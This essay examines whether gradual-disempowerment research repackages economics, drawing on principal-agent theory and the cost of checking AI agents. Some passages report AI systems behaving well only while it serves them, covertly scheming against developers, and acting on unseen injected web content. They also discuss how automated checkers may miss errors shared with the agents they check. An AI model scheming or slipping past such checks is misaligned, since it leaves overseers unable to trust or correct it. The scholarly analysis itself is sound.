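# Does structural AI risk research merely repackage economics and political science?

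## What gradual disempowerment claims

Structural AI risk is harm that arises from how artificial intelligence changes incentives and institutions, rather than from one accident or one malicious user. Researchers in AI safety and AI governance study it alongside the more familiar worry that a powerful AI system might turn on its makers. Their best-known thesis, gradual disempowerment, is that as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, people lose influence over each of these step by step, without any revolt by the machines. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues gave the thesis its standard form in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) and presented a version at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues, as the position paper *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. By October 2026 the general press had covered it,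 with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

Much of the argument for gradual disempowerment concerns wages, taxes, lobbying and mass culture, which economists and political scientists were studying long before anyone worried about AI. It is fair to ask whether the thesis adds anything to their work besides new names, and answering that requires a fairly exact understanding of the thesis.

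### Where the idea comes from

The word "structural" goes back to Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an essay for the law and security site Lawfare. At the time, people in AI policy mostly sorted risks into misuse (someone makes a deepfake to disrupt an election) and accidents (a self-driving car misreads the road). Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this missed a great deal, because both categories focus on the last step in a chain of causes. They use the example of the First World War. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, Europe's railways helped cause the war because their interlocking timetables meant governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Nobody misused the railways and they worked as intended, so their role fits neither category.

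On this view, a risk is structural if changing one person's behaviour would barely affect it, because somebody else in the same position would face the same pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope got so steep than what set the snow moving. They argue that AI changes the situation in which people act, for instance by making it more attractive to substitute capital for labour, and that the situation also shapes how people build and use AI. As an example of the latter, they cite the fatal Uber crash of 2018, in which the self-driving car detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. At the time, their new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

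Zwetsloot and Dafoe also wanted social scientists and historians in the discussion, since many of them spend their careers studying bad outcomes that nobody intended.

Other AI researchers were meanwhile describing how people might lose control slowly. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) described two connected scenarios, one slow and one sudden. In the slow one, machine learning greatly improves society's ability to pursue measurable goals, such as higher profits or fewer reported crimes, but does much less to improve its ability to pursue what those measures stand for. Police forces reduce complaints by hiding their failures, and companies raise profits by manipulating customers. Human reasoning gradually loses its influence over what happens. In the sudden scenario, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence, behave well as long as that helps them, and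 then fail together in a crisis. Christiano remarked that in the short term the slow scenario would not look so different from corporate lobbying or principal-agent problems, the familiar difficulty of getting someone who works for you to serve your interests. He also wrote that none of the concerns were novel.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts society-wide AI risks by who is accountable for them. It starts with risks for which no one in particular is accountable, citing Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Its main story for this category is the "production web". Firms adopt software that helps managers, then software that replaces managers and staff, and firms that hold out lose business to faster rivals. The technology makes its users better off for a long time. But automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and freight come to trade mostly with one another, until they can operate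 without human input. They then have no business reason to protect people, and they deplete farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes *decisive* risk, a single abrupt event, from *accumulative* risk, in which smaller harms weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from. ("Existential" here covers both extinction and any other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.) Gradual disempowerment is also a slow scenario, but it needs no trigger or collapse, and the economy could boom throughout.

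### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues borrow a word from technical AI research, where an AI system is *aligned* if it does what its makers or users want. They apply it to whole economies, cultures and states, which count as aligned to the extent that they reward and produce outcomes people prefer. Their argument has six claims. In paraphrase, and with a note on whether each concerns society or the technology:

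1. Large societal systems such as governments and markets shape our collective future, and at present they broadly give people what they want. Nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so. *Society as it is.*
2. These systems stay aligned in two ways. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the systems also rely on human labour and thought. It is hard to see how much the reliance matters, because nobody has ever lived without it. *Society as it is.*
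3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both ways of keeping them aligned weaken, and what they produce may drift away from what people want. *AI, since AI is what would end the reliance.*
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do, and so widen the gap. *Both: the bad rewards exist now, the more effective pursuit is about AI.*
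5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse. Money buys influence over regulation, for example, and favourable regulation brings in more money. *Society as it is.*
6. If the systems drift far enough, and especially if they drift together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe. *A forecast about a society with AI in it, which rests on the other five.*

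The argument depends heavily on a premise that the list only implies, that machines will become more competitive than people in almost every role in these systems, including paid work, decision-making, art and even companionship. Kulveit and colleagues don't assume a sudden jump in ability or AI systems that conspire. They also don't think engineers could prevent disempowerment just by making every AI system do exactly what its owner wants. A company could still replace its staff with perfectly obedient software, and a company that declined to do so would risk losing out to one that did.

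The argument relies mostly on two ways of keeping a system aligned. *Explicit alignment* is the steering people do on purpose, through votes, strikes, boycotts and consumer choice. *Implicit alignment* is an institution's tendency to serve human interests because it needs people's work, taxes, obedience and attention. Kulveit and colleagues use coffee as an example of an economy that supplies what people want. The alignment in this example is all explicit. People like coffee and will pay for it, so firms produce it without a planner telling them to. If customers dislike how a coffee chain treats its growers, they can buy elsewhere or vote for a party that promises to regulate it.

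The implicit part, which is easier to miss, comes from the need for workers. People have to pick the beans, drive the lorry and serve customers, and they need food, tolerable health and a reason to turn up. Even owners who care only about profit have to pay them, and the workers spend that pay on things they want, including coffee.

If machines do the picking, driving and serving, the owners no longer have to keep the people who did those jobs healthy or content, so those people lose their implicit influence. Less obviously, their explicit influence weakens too. Strikes need workers, and a boycott hurts in proportion to what the boycotters would have spent, which for most people comes from wages. The chain would still sell to anyone who could pay, but it might do better business supplying other automated firms.

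### Economy, culture and state

Kulveit and colleagues think AI differs from earlier labour-saving machines. When tractors took over certain tasks, people could move to others, but a technology that can match human thinking in general might take over the new tasks too. Competitive pressure would lead managers to hand AI work first and then decisions, such as where to invest, until much of business ran too fast for anyone to follow. As wages shrank as a share of national income, ordinary people would also account for less of total spending, and production would shift towards what other buyers pay for.

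In Kulveit and colleagues' account, culture includes beliefs, customs and stories as well as art, and it evolves as people copy some of it and drop the rest. Culture has so far needed human minds to carry it, which puts some limit on how harmful it can be to those people. That limit weakens because AI systems can write, recommend and increasingly consume cultural material. An idea might then spread because AI systems readily reproduce it, or because AI-made content exploits human vulnerabilities, a danger that Jedlička (2026) includes in his summary of the thesis in *Why do we need social singularity?* David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, raised the same worry in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. Culture has long helped people to flourish, he said, but it could drift in anti-human directions once much of it passes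 from machine to machine.

Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and office staff, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need explains much of why governments take care of them. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented, an argument Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine have developed as "the intelligence curse". As Duvenaud told Wiblin, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He expects elections to continue, but candidates would promise to protect human jobs and then find in office that competitive pressure had left them no workable way to do it. Perhaps 30 or 40% of people would have a huge amount of free time to protest, and a government that no longer needed them at work would have less reason to tolerate the protests. Jedlička describes the end state as a techno-bureaucracy under AI that is effective but lacks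 democratic participation.

People could respond by using one system to rein in another, as they often have when voters got the state to restrain companies or public opinion restrained the state. Kulveit and colleagues' claim of mutual reinforcement is that this remedy may fail when all three systems drift at once. Suppose a country tries to protect human jobs by law. Firms that gain from replacing workers with AI have a motive to fight the law, and their gains give them more money to spend on lobbying and winning over the public. If the law weakens, they replace more workers and their profits grow again. The treasury then collects more tax from those firms and less from wage earners, so ministers have less to lose by ignoring wage earners. AI also gives the state new means of shaping what people read and believe, which makes it harder for them to organise against these changes.

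### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks but their lives stay comfortable, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they lose the means to meet basic needs. They apply the distinction to the economy, culture and the state. In the economy, relative disempowerment would mean that people consume more than ever but account for a tiny share of all spending, while absolute disempowerment would mean that they can't afford food or land. A culture might offer people endless entertainment while they no longer set its direction, or it might become harmful or unintelligible to them. A state could provide generously for its citizens without listening to them, or it could stop protecting them.

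In Duvenaud's account, the relative kind is an early stage of the absolute kind. He told Wiblin that the short run would probably look very good for the average person, with most goods and services much cheaper and people living in something like luxury apartments while the machine economy grew around them. That might last a long time. The frightening phase starts after enough doublings of that economy, when some basic resource runs short. He mentions land and power but has no strong view on which it would be. By then an acre that keeps a few people in comfort has a very high opportunity cost, because the same land and energy could run an enormous amount of computation. He imagines the government, or the rest of the economy, coming to regard such a household as criminally decadent, on the ground that its acre could support millions of more deserving virtual beings. A family whose income has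 risen tenfold can still be ruined if land prices have risen a hundredfold.

Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe in itself. They think it could plausibly end in extinction or something like it, because the loss would be worldwide and because human flourishing uses a globally significant amount of resources. They also think nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing it. Duvenaud puts the probability of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%, though that figure is not for gradual disempowerment alone. He thinks the most likely future is one where society goes some way down the gradual path and then loses control faster, either because technical alignment fails or because of a quicker takeover. He is less sure that the gradual path would run to its end, and told Wiblin that he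 has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans wouldn't go on collecting some small rent forever.

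## What it means to repackage an older theory

To say that a theory merely *repackages* an older one is to claim that it restates the older theory under new names and adds no premise, prediction or method. Christiano's remark that none of his concerns were novel is a weaker claim, because much original work is built from ideas that are not new.

Repackaging is easy to confuse with application, synthesis, extension and independent rediscovery. An old theory holds that rulers who need taxes have to bargain with the people who pay them. Someone who only renames this "fiscal alignment" has repackaged it. Someone who uses it to forecast the politics of a country that has just struck oil has *applied* it, since the theory stays the same and only the facts are new. A *synthesis* combines it with another theory, perhaps one about lobbying, and is worth having if the two together lead to a conclusion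 that neither leads to alone. An *extension* adds a premise, or drops one that earlier writers took for granted, such as that soldiers and tax collectors will be human. *Independent rediscovery* happens when someone who has read none of this literature works out the same idea. The result can match the older theory as closely as a repackaged version does. The two differ in how the author reached the idea, which readers often can't determine from the text alone.

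### Merton on old ideas and new ones

Rediscovery is so common that a close resemblance between two theories is weak evidence that one was copied from the other. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1963) wrote that researchers had independently made similar discoveries thousands of times, sometimes at almost the same time and sometimes years apart. He thought a discovery became virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools had accumulated and enough people were looking at the same problem.

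*What's in a name?* describes a case from biochemistry. Proteins constantly flex, and in the 1960s biochemists proposed that a small molecule binds to a protein when the protein happens to be in a shape that fits. They called this "fluctuation fit". Decades later, other researchers arrived at the same idea and called it "conformational selection". The paper treats such cases as delayed recognition, in which a significant discovery goes unused or unappreciated.

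In the 1968 edition of *Social Theory and Social Structure*, Merton distinguished three degrees of resemblance between an earlier text and a later one. In a *rediscovery*, both contain substantially the same idea with the same implications. In an *anticipation*, the earlier text contains part of the idea but does not develop the same implications. In an *adumbration*, the earlier text only hints vaguely at the idea and develops almost none of its implications.

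He also warned against *adumbrationism*, the habit of searching old books for hints of a new idea and then treating each hint as the whole idea. Historians of science call much the same habit "precursoritis". The mistake is easy to make when you already know the new idea. A fair test is whether someone who had only the old book would have drawn the new conclusion. An economist of the 1820s who feared that machines would make workers redundant at most anticipated gradual disempowerment, unless he also worked out what would happen to the workers' influence over their government.

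### Two names for one thing

Psychologists have a similar problem and better tests for it. In 1927 the psychologist Truman Kelley described the *jangle fallacy*, the error of assuming that two things differ because they have different names. His example was intelligence and school achievement, which testers treated as separate although their tests measured largely the same thing. The *jingle fallacy* is the opposite error of assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. Kulveit and colleagues run some risk of this error when they use "aligned" for both software and states.

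To find out whether a newly named trait is redundant, psychologists usually give the same people questionnaires for the new trait and the old one, and correlate the scores. Random error in the questionnaires lowers the correlation, so they correct it by dividing by the square root of the product of the two questionnaires' reliabilities. Reliability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how consistent a questionnaire's scores are. If both reliabilities are 0.8 and the scores correlate at 0.72, the corrected correlation is 0.72 / √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.9, and the two names probably refer to much the same trait. Psychologists also check whether both scores correlate with the same other variables, and whether adding the new score to the old one improves predictions of, say, exam results.

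"Grit", a popular name for perseverance and steady interest in long-term goals, did rather badly on these tests. Credé, Tynan and Harms (2017), in *Much Ado About Grit*, pooled 88 samples and found a corrected correlation of 0.84 with conscientiousness, a trait psychologists had measured for decades. But the perseverance half of the scale still helped predict academic performance after they controlled for conscientiousness. So grit was mostly conscientiousness under a new name, though the perseverance half may have been worth keeping.

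### Four questions for each older theory

We can use four questions to check whether structural AI risk research repackages an older theory. Since two theories can't be correlated, the questions compare what follows from each, what each predicts and what each lets people measure.

1. *Does the AI claim follow from the older theory without a new premise?* The way to find out is to write down the older theory's premises, add the relevant facts about AI, and see whether the claim follows. If it doesn't, whatever is missing is the new premise.
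2. *Does the AI claim predict anything different?* The comparison is with what the older theory would predict given the same facts about AI. Otherwise any forecast that mentions AI would count as different.
3. *Does it bring a method or a measurement?* Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much influence people are losing. A proposal counts for something, though a working measure would count for a good deal more.
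4. *Do its authors acknowledge the debt?*

The hard part of the first question is telling a new fact from a new premise. Economists' task-based models, in which people or machines do each of many tasks, already include the share of tasks that machines do. Setting that share close to 100% applies the existing theory, however startling the result. But if a theory of the state rests on the unstated assumption that soldiers can desert, dropping that assumption because robots don't desert changes the theory, even though a fact about AI prompted the change.

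Acknowledging the older theory matters mainly when the AI claim adds nothing to it. Someone who openly uses the theory of oil states to think about AI revenue has applied it, while someone who presents the same reasoning as a new theory has repackaged it or unknowingly rediscovered it. If the claim adds a premise, a missing citation is poor scholarship but doesn't make the claim less original. Missing citations can also be innocent. Some ideas become so familiar that people stop citing their source, which Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". Chemists, for example, seldom cite Mendeleev for the periodic table.

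### Social capital as a trial case

Sociologists have had this argument about "social capital", a term for what people gain from knowing and trusting one another, such as a neighbour's help with the children or a former colleague's tip about a vacancy. The American sociologist James Coleman did much to popularise the term with a 1988 essay that linked close ties around families to lower school drop-out. Other writers soon used it to explain the fortunes of whole regions.

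The French sociologist Émile Durkheim already had every premise needed for the basic claim that belonging to groups does people good in the 1890s. Social Capital Research's *Evolution of the concept of social capital* traces the core intuitions behind social capital to Durkheim, Weber and Marx, among others, and cites Kawachi and colleagues, who suggested in 2004 that some approaches are little more than old wine in new bottles. It also lists Rousseau and Locke's work on civil society as ancestors, and Merton's warning starts to apply to these earlier sources.

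The idea of social capital yields few predictions about individuals that differ from the older theory's. It yields more about communities, for instance that regions with many clubs and choirs get better government. Portes (1998), in *Social Capital*, was wary of extending the idea to communities, partly because the reasoning can be circular. A writer may credit a town with social capital because it runs well, and then use that social capital to explain why it runs well.

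Researchers using the concept of social capital did build surveys to measure trust, membership and personal contacts, which let them compare places. Credit for earlier work was uneven. Coleman's essay credits the economist Glenn Loury but does not mention Pierre Bourdieu, the French sociologist who had already written about social capital and schooling.

The charge of repackaging therefore fits the claim about individuals fairly well and the claim about regions poorly, though the regional claim may be wrong for other reasons. Portes thought "social capital" had a definite place in sociology as shorthand for the good effects of sociability, but that stretching the term too far might make it useless. The charge could easily fit some claims in structural AI risk research and not others.

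### The charge against structural AI risk research

No named critic seems to have set out the whole charge in print, so it has to be reconstructed. The closest published criticisms are different. The economist Robin Hanson objected that Christiano's scenario fits badly with the economics of agency, not that it copies it. Tyler Cowen, also an economist, called the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* one of the smarter ones he had seen but was far from convinced by it, and asked, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" If they never were, the condition is old, but the theory of it could still be new. Cowen also objected that a lone individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against them, with or without AI, and yet people seldom collude enough to exploit this, which is a reason to think the thesis false rather than unoriginal.

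Comparisons of AI with markets and corporations come closer to the charge of repackaging, because they suggest that people already live among systems nobody controls. One reader made a related charge in an online comment on the paper, arguing that most of its concerns lead back to the ordinary question of what, or whom, an AI is aligned with. That would make the paper a repackaging of technical alignment research rather than of economics.

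Put together as strongly as the material allows, the charge runs like this:

1. Each main claim about gradual disempowerment has a counterpart in older work. Economists have models of machines replacing workers, political scientists have theories of taxation and of oil states, and public choice covers lobbying. Marxists and critics of mass culture have long written about systems that escape human control.
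2. These counterparts are more than hints. Once we grant that AI can replace people almost everywhere, the older theories yield the AI claims with no further premise.
3. Putting the theories side by side yields nothing that they don't yield separately.
4. AI researchers have brought no prediction, method or measurement that the older fields lacked.
5. So structural AI risk research merely repackages economics, political science and social theory.

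The existence of counterparts is the easiest part of the charge to defend and the least informative, because an adumbrationist, who finds new ideas foreshadowed in old work, would also produce a long list of ancestors. Much more depends on whether the older theories imply the AI claims once we grant that AI can replace people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a sympathetic reader, praises the paper as a "nice lens" on competitive and structural pressures. A critic could accept that, since a lens need not contain a new theory. But the notes also pick out a claim that the older theories may not imply, which is that AI would free culture from having to keep people productive and alive. To sustain the charge, a critic would have to find that claim in older work or derive it from something there.

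The idea that the economy, culture and the state make one another worse combines existing theories, and whether it adds anything to them depends on what each implies about remedies. Suppose that under a theory of automation, governments can still compensate displaced workers, and that under a theory of lobbying, voters can still restrain firms. If combining the theories shows that neither remedy works when workers lose their income and their political influence together, the combination has produced a new conclusion, unless writers on lobbying had already drawn it.

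The word "merely" also means that one genuinely new premise is enough to refute the charge as worded. A critic could then claim instead that most of the research is repackaging, which would still be an uncomfortable finding.

Even if gradual disempowerment entirely repackages older theories, that would not show that it is false or unlikely. If the thesis follows from well-tested economics and political science plus plausible facts about AI, it has better support than if someone had invented it from scratch in 2025. It would also inherit any problems with the older theories, including objections that AI researchers may not have read.

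Merton pointed out that people had been rediscovering his own idea about multiple discoveries for at least a century and a half, among them Comte, Engels and Einstein, yet it seemed "permanently condemned to repetition without extension". The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber published an influential version in 1917. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 cases, but forty years later hardly anyone had built on their list.

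*Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) tested the idea on a large scale. From a database of more than 40 million articles, the study took 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced earlier work, and treated those with the same most-cited reference as sibling breakthroughs. Under Merton's mathematical model, the number of siblings would follow a Poisson distribution, in which very large groups are rare, but the data had far more large groups than the model allows. Papers can share a most-cited reference without making the same discovery, so the study also examined three other collections, including 264 of Merton's historical cases. It concluded that the evidence contradicts his mathematics but supports his central claim that discoveries arise from their historical context rather than from isolated genius.

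## Principal-agent theory and delegation to AI

Principal-agent theory is the part of economics closest in language to AI alignment. It concerns a *principal* who delegates a task to an *agent* whose interests partly differ from the principal's. Shareholders and managers are the usual example, and political scientists have applied the theory to voters and the politicians they elect. The theory is a multiple discovery of the kind Merton described. Zhang and Papagiannidis (2025), in *Agency Theory*, trace it to Stephen Ross and Barry Mitnick, who published largely independent versions in 1973.

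If AI alignment is the principal-agent problem with a machine as the agent, economists have been working on it for half a century. In 2019 and 2020, a few economists and AI researchers debated how much that work shows about alignment. Their debate is hard to follow without the basic model.

### The basic model

Suppose the owner of a small firm hires a salesperson to win a contract worth 100. He wins it 80% of the time if he works hard and 40% of the time if he doesn't, and he would want at least 10 in extra pay to work hard. The owner sees only whether he wins the contract, so if he loses it through lack of effort, he can blame bad luck. Economists call his effort a *hidden action*.

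The owner offers a bonus *b* if the contract comes in and nothing if it doesn't. Her offer has to satisfy two conditions:

- The *incentive constraint*: hard work must be at least as good for the salesperson as slacking. So 0.8b − 10 ≥ 0.4b, which means b ≥ 25.
- The *participation constraint*: the job must be at least as good as his next-best option, which we can set at 0. So 0.8b − 10 ≥ 0, which means b ≥ 12.5.

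A bonus of 25 satisfies both. His expected pay is 0.8 × 25 = 20, although his effort costs him only 10. The other 10 is an *agency rent*, the extra pay an agent gets, beyond the least he would have accepted, because the principal can't fully observe or control him. The owner expects to keep 80 − 20 = 60. Without a bonus he would slack and she would expect 40, so she gains even after paying the rent.

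The size of the rent depends heavily on the details:

| Situation | Expected pay | Agency rent | Owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| The owner can see effort | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| The salesperson gets 15 for success and pays a fine of 10 for failure | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| The contract's value and the cost of effort both double | 40 | 20 | 120 |
| Slacking wins the contract 60% of the time, not 40% | 40 | 30 | 40 |

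The case with the fine shows that hidden effort doesn't produce a rent by itself; in this example, the salesperson must also be unable to pay for failure. In the last case the rent is so large that the owner would do better to pay no bonus and let him slack, since she would then expect 60. A principal who understands her situation never has to accept a ruinous contract, because she can always settle for less effort or not hire anyone.

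Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, gives the general version. The principal chooses an effort level e and a payment rule s(x), where x is the result, to solve:

maximise E[x − s(x) | e]

subject to E[u(s(x)) − c(e) | e] ≥ E[u(s(x)) − c(e′) | e′] for every other effort e′,

and E[u(s(x)) − c(e) | e] ≥ U.

Here E means the expected value, u is how much the agent values money, c is the cost of effort and U is what he could get elsewhere. The two conditions are again the incentive and participation constraints. One result is the *informativeness principle*, under which an extra piece of information is worth having if and only if it reveals something about the agent's actions that the outcome alone doesn't. A perfect report on the salesperson's effort would be worth up to 10 to the owner, since it would save her the rent.

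### Work that is only partly measurable

Most jobs consist of several tasks, and some are much easier to measure than others. In 1991 Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed how this should affect pay. Suppose the salesperson also looks after the firm's reputation, which customer feedback measures badly. His time is limited, so a large sales bonus draws him away from that work. The owner should therefore weaken the bonus, even though she can measure sales perfectly. If she can't measure reputation at all, and the firm can't do without it, she may do best to pay a flat salary.

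Holmström uses Wells Fargo as a warning. The bank judged its branch managers daily on sales targets, and some of them opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The fake accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million. It paid $185 million in penalties, and thousands of employees lost their jobs.

This closely resembles the slower failure in *What failure looks like*, where companies and police forces pursue measurable goals. Christiano predicts that machine learning will make this problem worse, a claim about AI that applies the older theory without changing it.

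The older remedy, a flat salary, may not carry over to AI, though. It works only if the employee will do a reasonable job without being paid by results, and many people will, out of habit or pride. Software that a firm has trained to maximise sales has no such habits unless somebody trains it to have them.

### The dispute over Christiano's scenario

Robin Hanson objected to Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He expected agency rents and losses to grow roughly in line with the activity that produces them. In the sales example, doubling the stakes doubles the rent, but it also doubles what the owner keeps. He read Christiano as predicting instead that more capable agents would take so much more that people would end up worse off than before, and he knew of nothing in the literature that supported this prediction.

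Economists have found many things that make delegation harder, such as hidden actions, noisy results, and agents who are hard to replace or who can easily coordinate, but greater intelligence is not one of them. Hanson pointed out that most models already assume perfectly rational agents, and that agents' rents in them are usually modest. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king who needs people to run his kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child would be worse off with more capable advisers.

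I would not count intelligence as the only worry even on Hanson's own list.

 Hidden actions and coordination could both become bigger problems when thousands of copies of one model work for different principals.

Christiano replied in the comments that the models assume the principal, too, is perfectly rational, so they don't cover a large gap in ability between principal and agent. He also thought ordinary rents would be enough for his scenario if AI systems kept them and turned them into influence. In the sales example, an owner who saves a tenth of her 60 adds 6 to her capital, while an agent that saves its whole rent adds 10. This assumes that an AI system could keep what it earned, but its owner might take the money.

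Hanson answered that Christiano's essay was plainly about agency failures and not just about who ends up richer. He wrote that the fear of machines becoming richer than people was very old, and that Christiano had presented his own worry as newer. He also asked for concrete models in which a gap in intelligence causes large agency losses, and said that existing models with a less rational principal showed no huge rents. A commenter asked which models he meant and searched the five review papers Hanson had cited, but found no such models.

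Stuart Armstrong, an AI researcher, disputed the example of the child king. Richard III was supposed to protect the young Edward V of England but deposed him, and the chief administrator of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, removed its ten-year-old king after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists mostly study agents whom courts can punish, and that nobody can count on courts or rivals to restrain a very powerful AI system. Zhang and Papagiannidis partly support him, finding that principal-agent theory works as expected where contracts are enforceable, monitoring is credible and output is measurable.

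However, Armstrong's cases don't show that cleverer advisers are more dangerous. To conclude that, we would need to know whether advisers deposed child rulers more often than adult ones.

In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the literature and consulted several contract theorists. They found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. Most models also assume the principal knows every action open to the agent, which rules out the case where an AI system does something disastrous that nobody had thought of. Daniel Garrett, one of the economists they consulted, thought the lack of work on such cases showed only that economists had not been much interested in them. Hanson was unpersuaded. He argued that principals in ordinary working life often don't know what their agents might do, so economists would have had good reason to model this if it mattered much.

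Carlier and Davidson partly agreed with Hanson about enforcement. They argued that if people found they couldn't hold AI systems to their contracts, they would stop using them. That is reasonable if people find out in time and can stop without losing too much.

Corporate lawyers do have a theory of principals who are less competent than their agents. *Principal Costs*, an essay on company law, argues that shareholders cause losses when they exercise control, partly through honest mistakes, and that a well-run firm minimises the combined losses from shareholders and managers. This explains why even a sole owner often hires a manager, and why some investors buy shares that give them no power to replace the directors. By the same reasoning, people would rationally hand over more control as AI systems became more competent, and could end up with very little even if no agent had cheated them.

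Neither side of the dispute showed that AI agents would earn ruinous rents, but Christiano's argument doesn't require rents that large. Principal-agent theory supports his first step, in which agents earn some rents. It explains little about how agents then use the money, which is the source of most of the danger in his scenario.

### Agents without interests of their own

The salesperson slacks because he prefers an easy life, but it is less clear what an AI agent prefers, if anything. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though this may change once they act for many people and organisations.

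Delegation can still go wrong without a conflict of interest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a purchasing agent that reads a vendor's web page that its principal never sees, and acts on information she would have rejected. She can see that the agent has placed forty orders, but not why. Paying it a bonus would achieve nothing, so she has to control what it can access and do. Letting it do more without asking saves her time reviewing its decisions, but more of them can go wrong.

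*Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) drops the assumption that the agent has interests. It treats a personal shopping assistant as something that turns a user's details and a list of prices into a recommendation. If the assistant recommends more expensive products to users who seem rich, without being asked to, it has failed them whether or not it has interests of its own.

Dropping the assumption of self-interest changes the theory, because incentive pay was its main remedy. But self-interest sometimes returns through the company that sells the AI. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) considers providers that charge by the *token*, a short chunk of text. Such a provider earns more when its system is long-winded, and it may secretly use a cheaper model to cut its costs. This is the hidden action of the basic principal-agent model, with the provider in the salesperson's place, although economists have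 more often studied how hard an agent works than which tool it secretly chooses.

Some AI researchers think their own field has been repackaging economics. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) looks at systems in which one AI model delegates work to others. The supervising model can't see everything the others have read, or follow how they reached an answer. There is also evidence that some models *scheme*, meaning they covertly pursue goals their developers never gave them. AI researchers have coined terms for this behavior, such as "covert subversion", but Rauba and colleagues argue that economists had already defined it and worked out remedies.

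They are probably right about the definitions. The remedies are more doubtful because many depend on offering the agent something it wants, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that lawyers and economists designed their tools for humans. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also notes that an AI agent may change after its principal has handed over authority, whereas an employee stays much the same person after signing a contract.

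Other researchers have borrowed from economics openly. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield start from the fact that no contract can cover every eventuality. They then apply what lawyers and economists know about gaps in contracts to AI systems whose instructions also have gaps.

### The cost of checking

If bonuses don't work on an AI agent, its principal has to rely more on checking what it does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the whole economy around the cost of that checking. The cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power grows. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it takes experts' time, and one expert can't judge the work of a hundred agents at once.

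In their model, the economy's capacity for measurable work is

L = T + s × A,

where T is the time people spend on such work, A is the work that AI agents could do and s is the share of it that people can verify. If agents could do 1,000 units of work and people could verify a tenth, only 100 units would add to real capacity. Firms have reason to use much of the rest anyway, since they keep the gains while everybody shares the risk. Catalini and colleagues call the result a "Trojan Horse" externality. (An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction.) The economy appears to boom while it fills up with work that meets its targets and misses the point.

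They also expect the supply of competent checkers to shrink. People become experts by doing junior work, which is often the first to be automated, and today's experts are turning what they know into training data.

Catalini and colleagues draw explicitly on Holmström and Milgrom for the idea that agents neglect what nobody measures. Their main addition is the claim about the two costs. Their argument depends heavily on this claim, which would fail if machines could do the checking cheaply and well.

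Recent experiments suggest that machines can do a fair amount of the checking. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) compared automated checkers using F1, a score that penalises both missed problems and false alarms, with a maximum of 1. A checker that read only the agent's response never scored above 0.70. One that could also inspect the agent's steps and their effects did far better, with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.97 when it ran on the strongest model. The informativeness principle would predict this, since the steps reveal things about the agent's conduct that its answer doesn't.

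Checking costs money even when it is automated. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) found that verifying every step of a coding agent's work raised the total cost to between 2.1 and 2.3 times that of the unchecked agent when a small separate checker did the work, and to between 3.0 and 3.9 times when the agent's own model did. A firm under pressure to cut costs might well skip the checking. But doubling an agent's cost adds little expense if the agent costs a small fraction of what a person would.

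Catalini and colleagues raise a different objection to machine checkers, which is that an AI system and its AI checker may share blind spots, so that the checker approves the mistakes it ought to catch. High test scores don't rule this out, because researchers can only compute them for tasks where they already know the right answer. We therefore know least about how good the checkers are on the work that people find hardest to verify.

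### When declining to delegate stops helping

Gradual disempowerment can happen without agents cheating or checks failing. Suppose the owner in the sales example replaces her salesperson with software that costs 10 to run and always does what she wants. She now keeps 70 instead of 60 and nobody earns an agency rent, so by the standards of principal-agent theory the change is a complete success.

But the salesperson has lost his 10, and with it some influence. In most uses of the theory, workers are the agents, and their rents count as a cost to the employer. Kulveit and colleagues look at much the same relationship from the workers' side. Part of what they call implicit alignment is the leverage people have because employers need them and can't fully control them. The older theory already implies that perfectly obedient machines would remove the rent, but it doesn't imply that society would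 become less responsive to people, because it is about what the principal gets.

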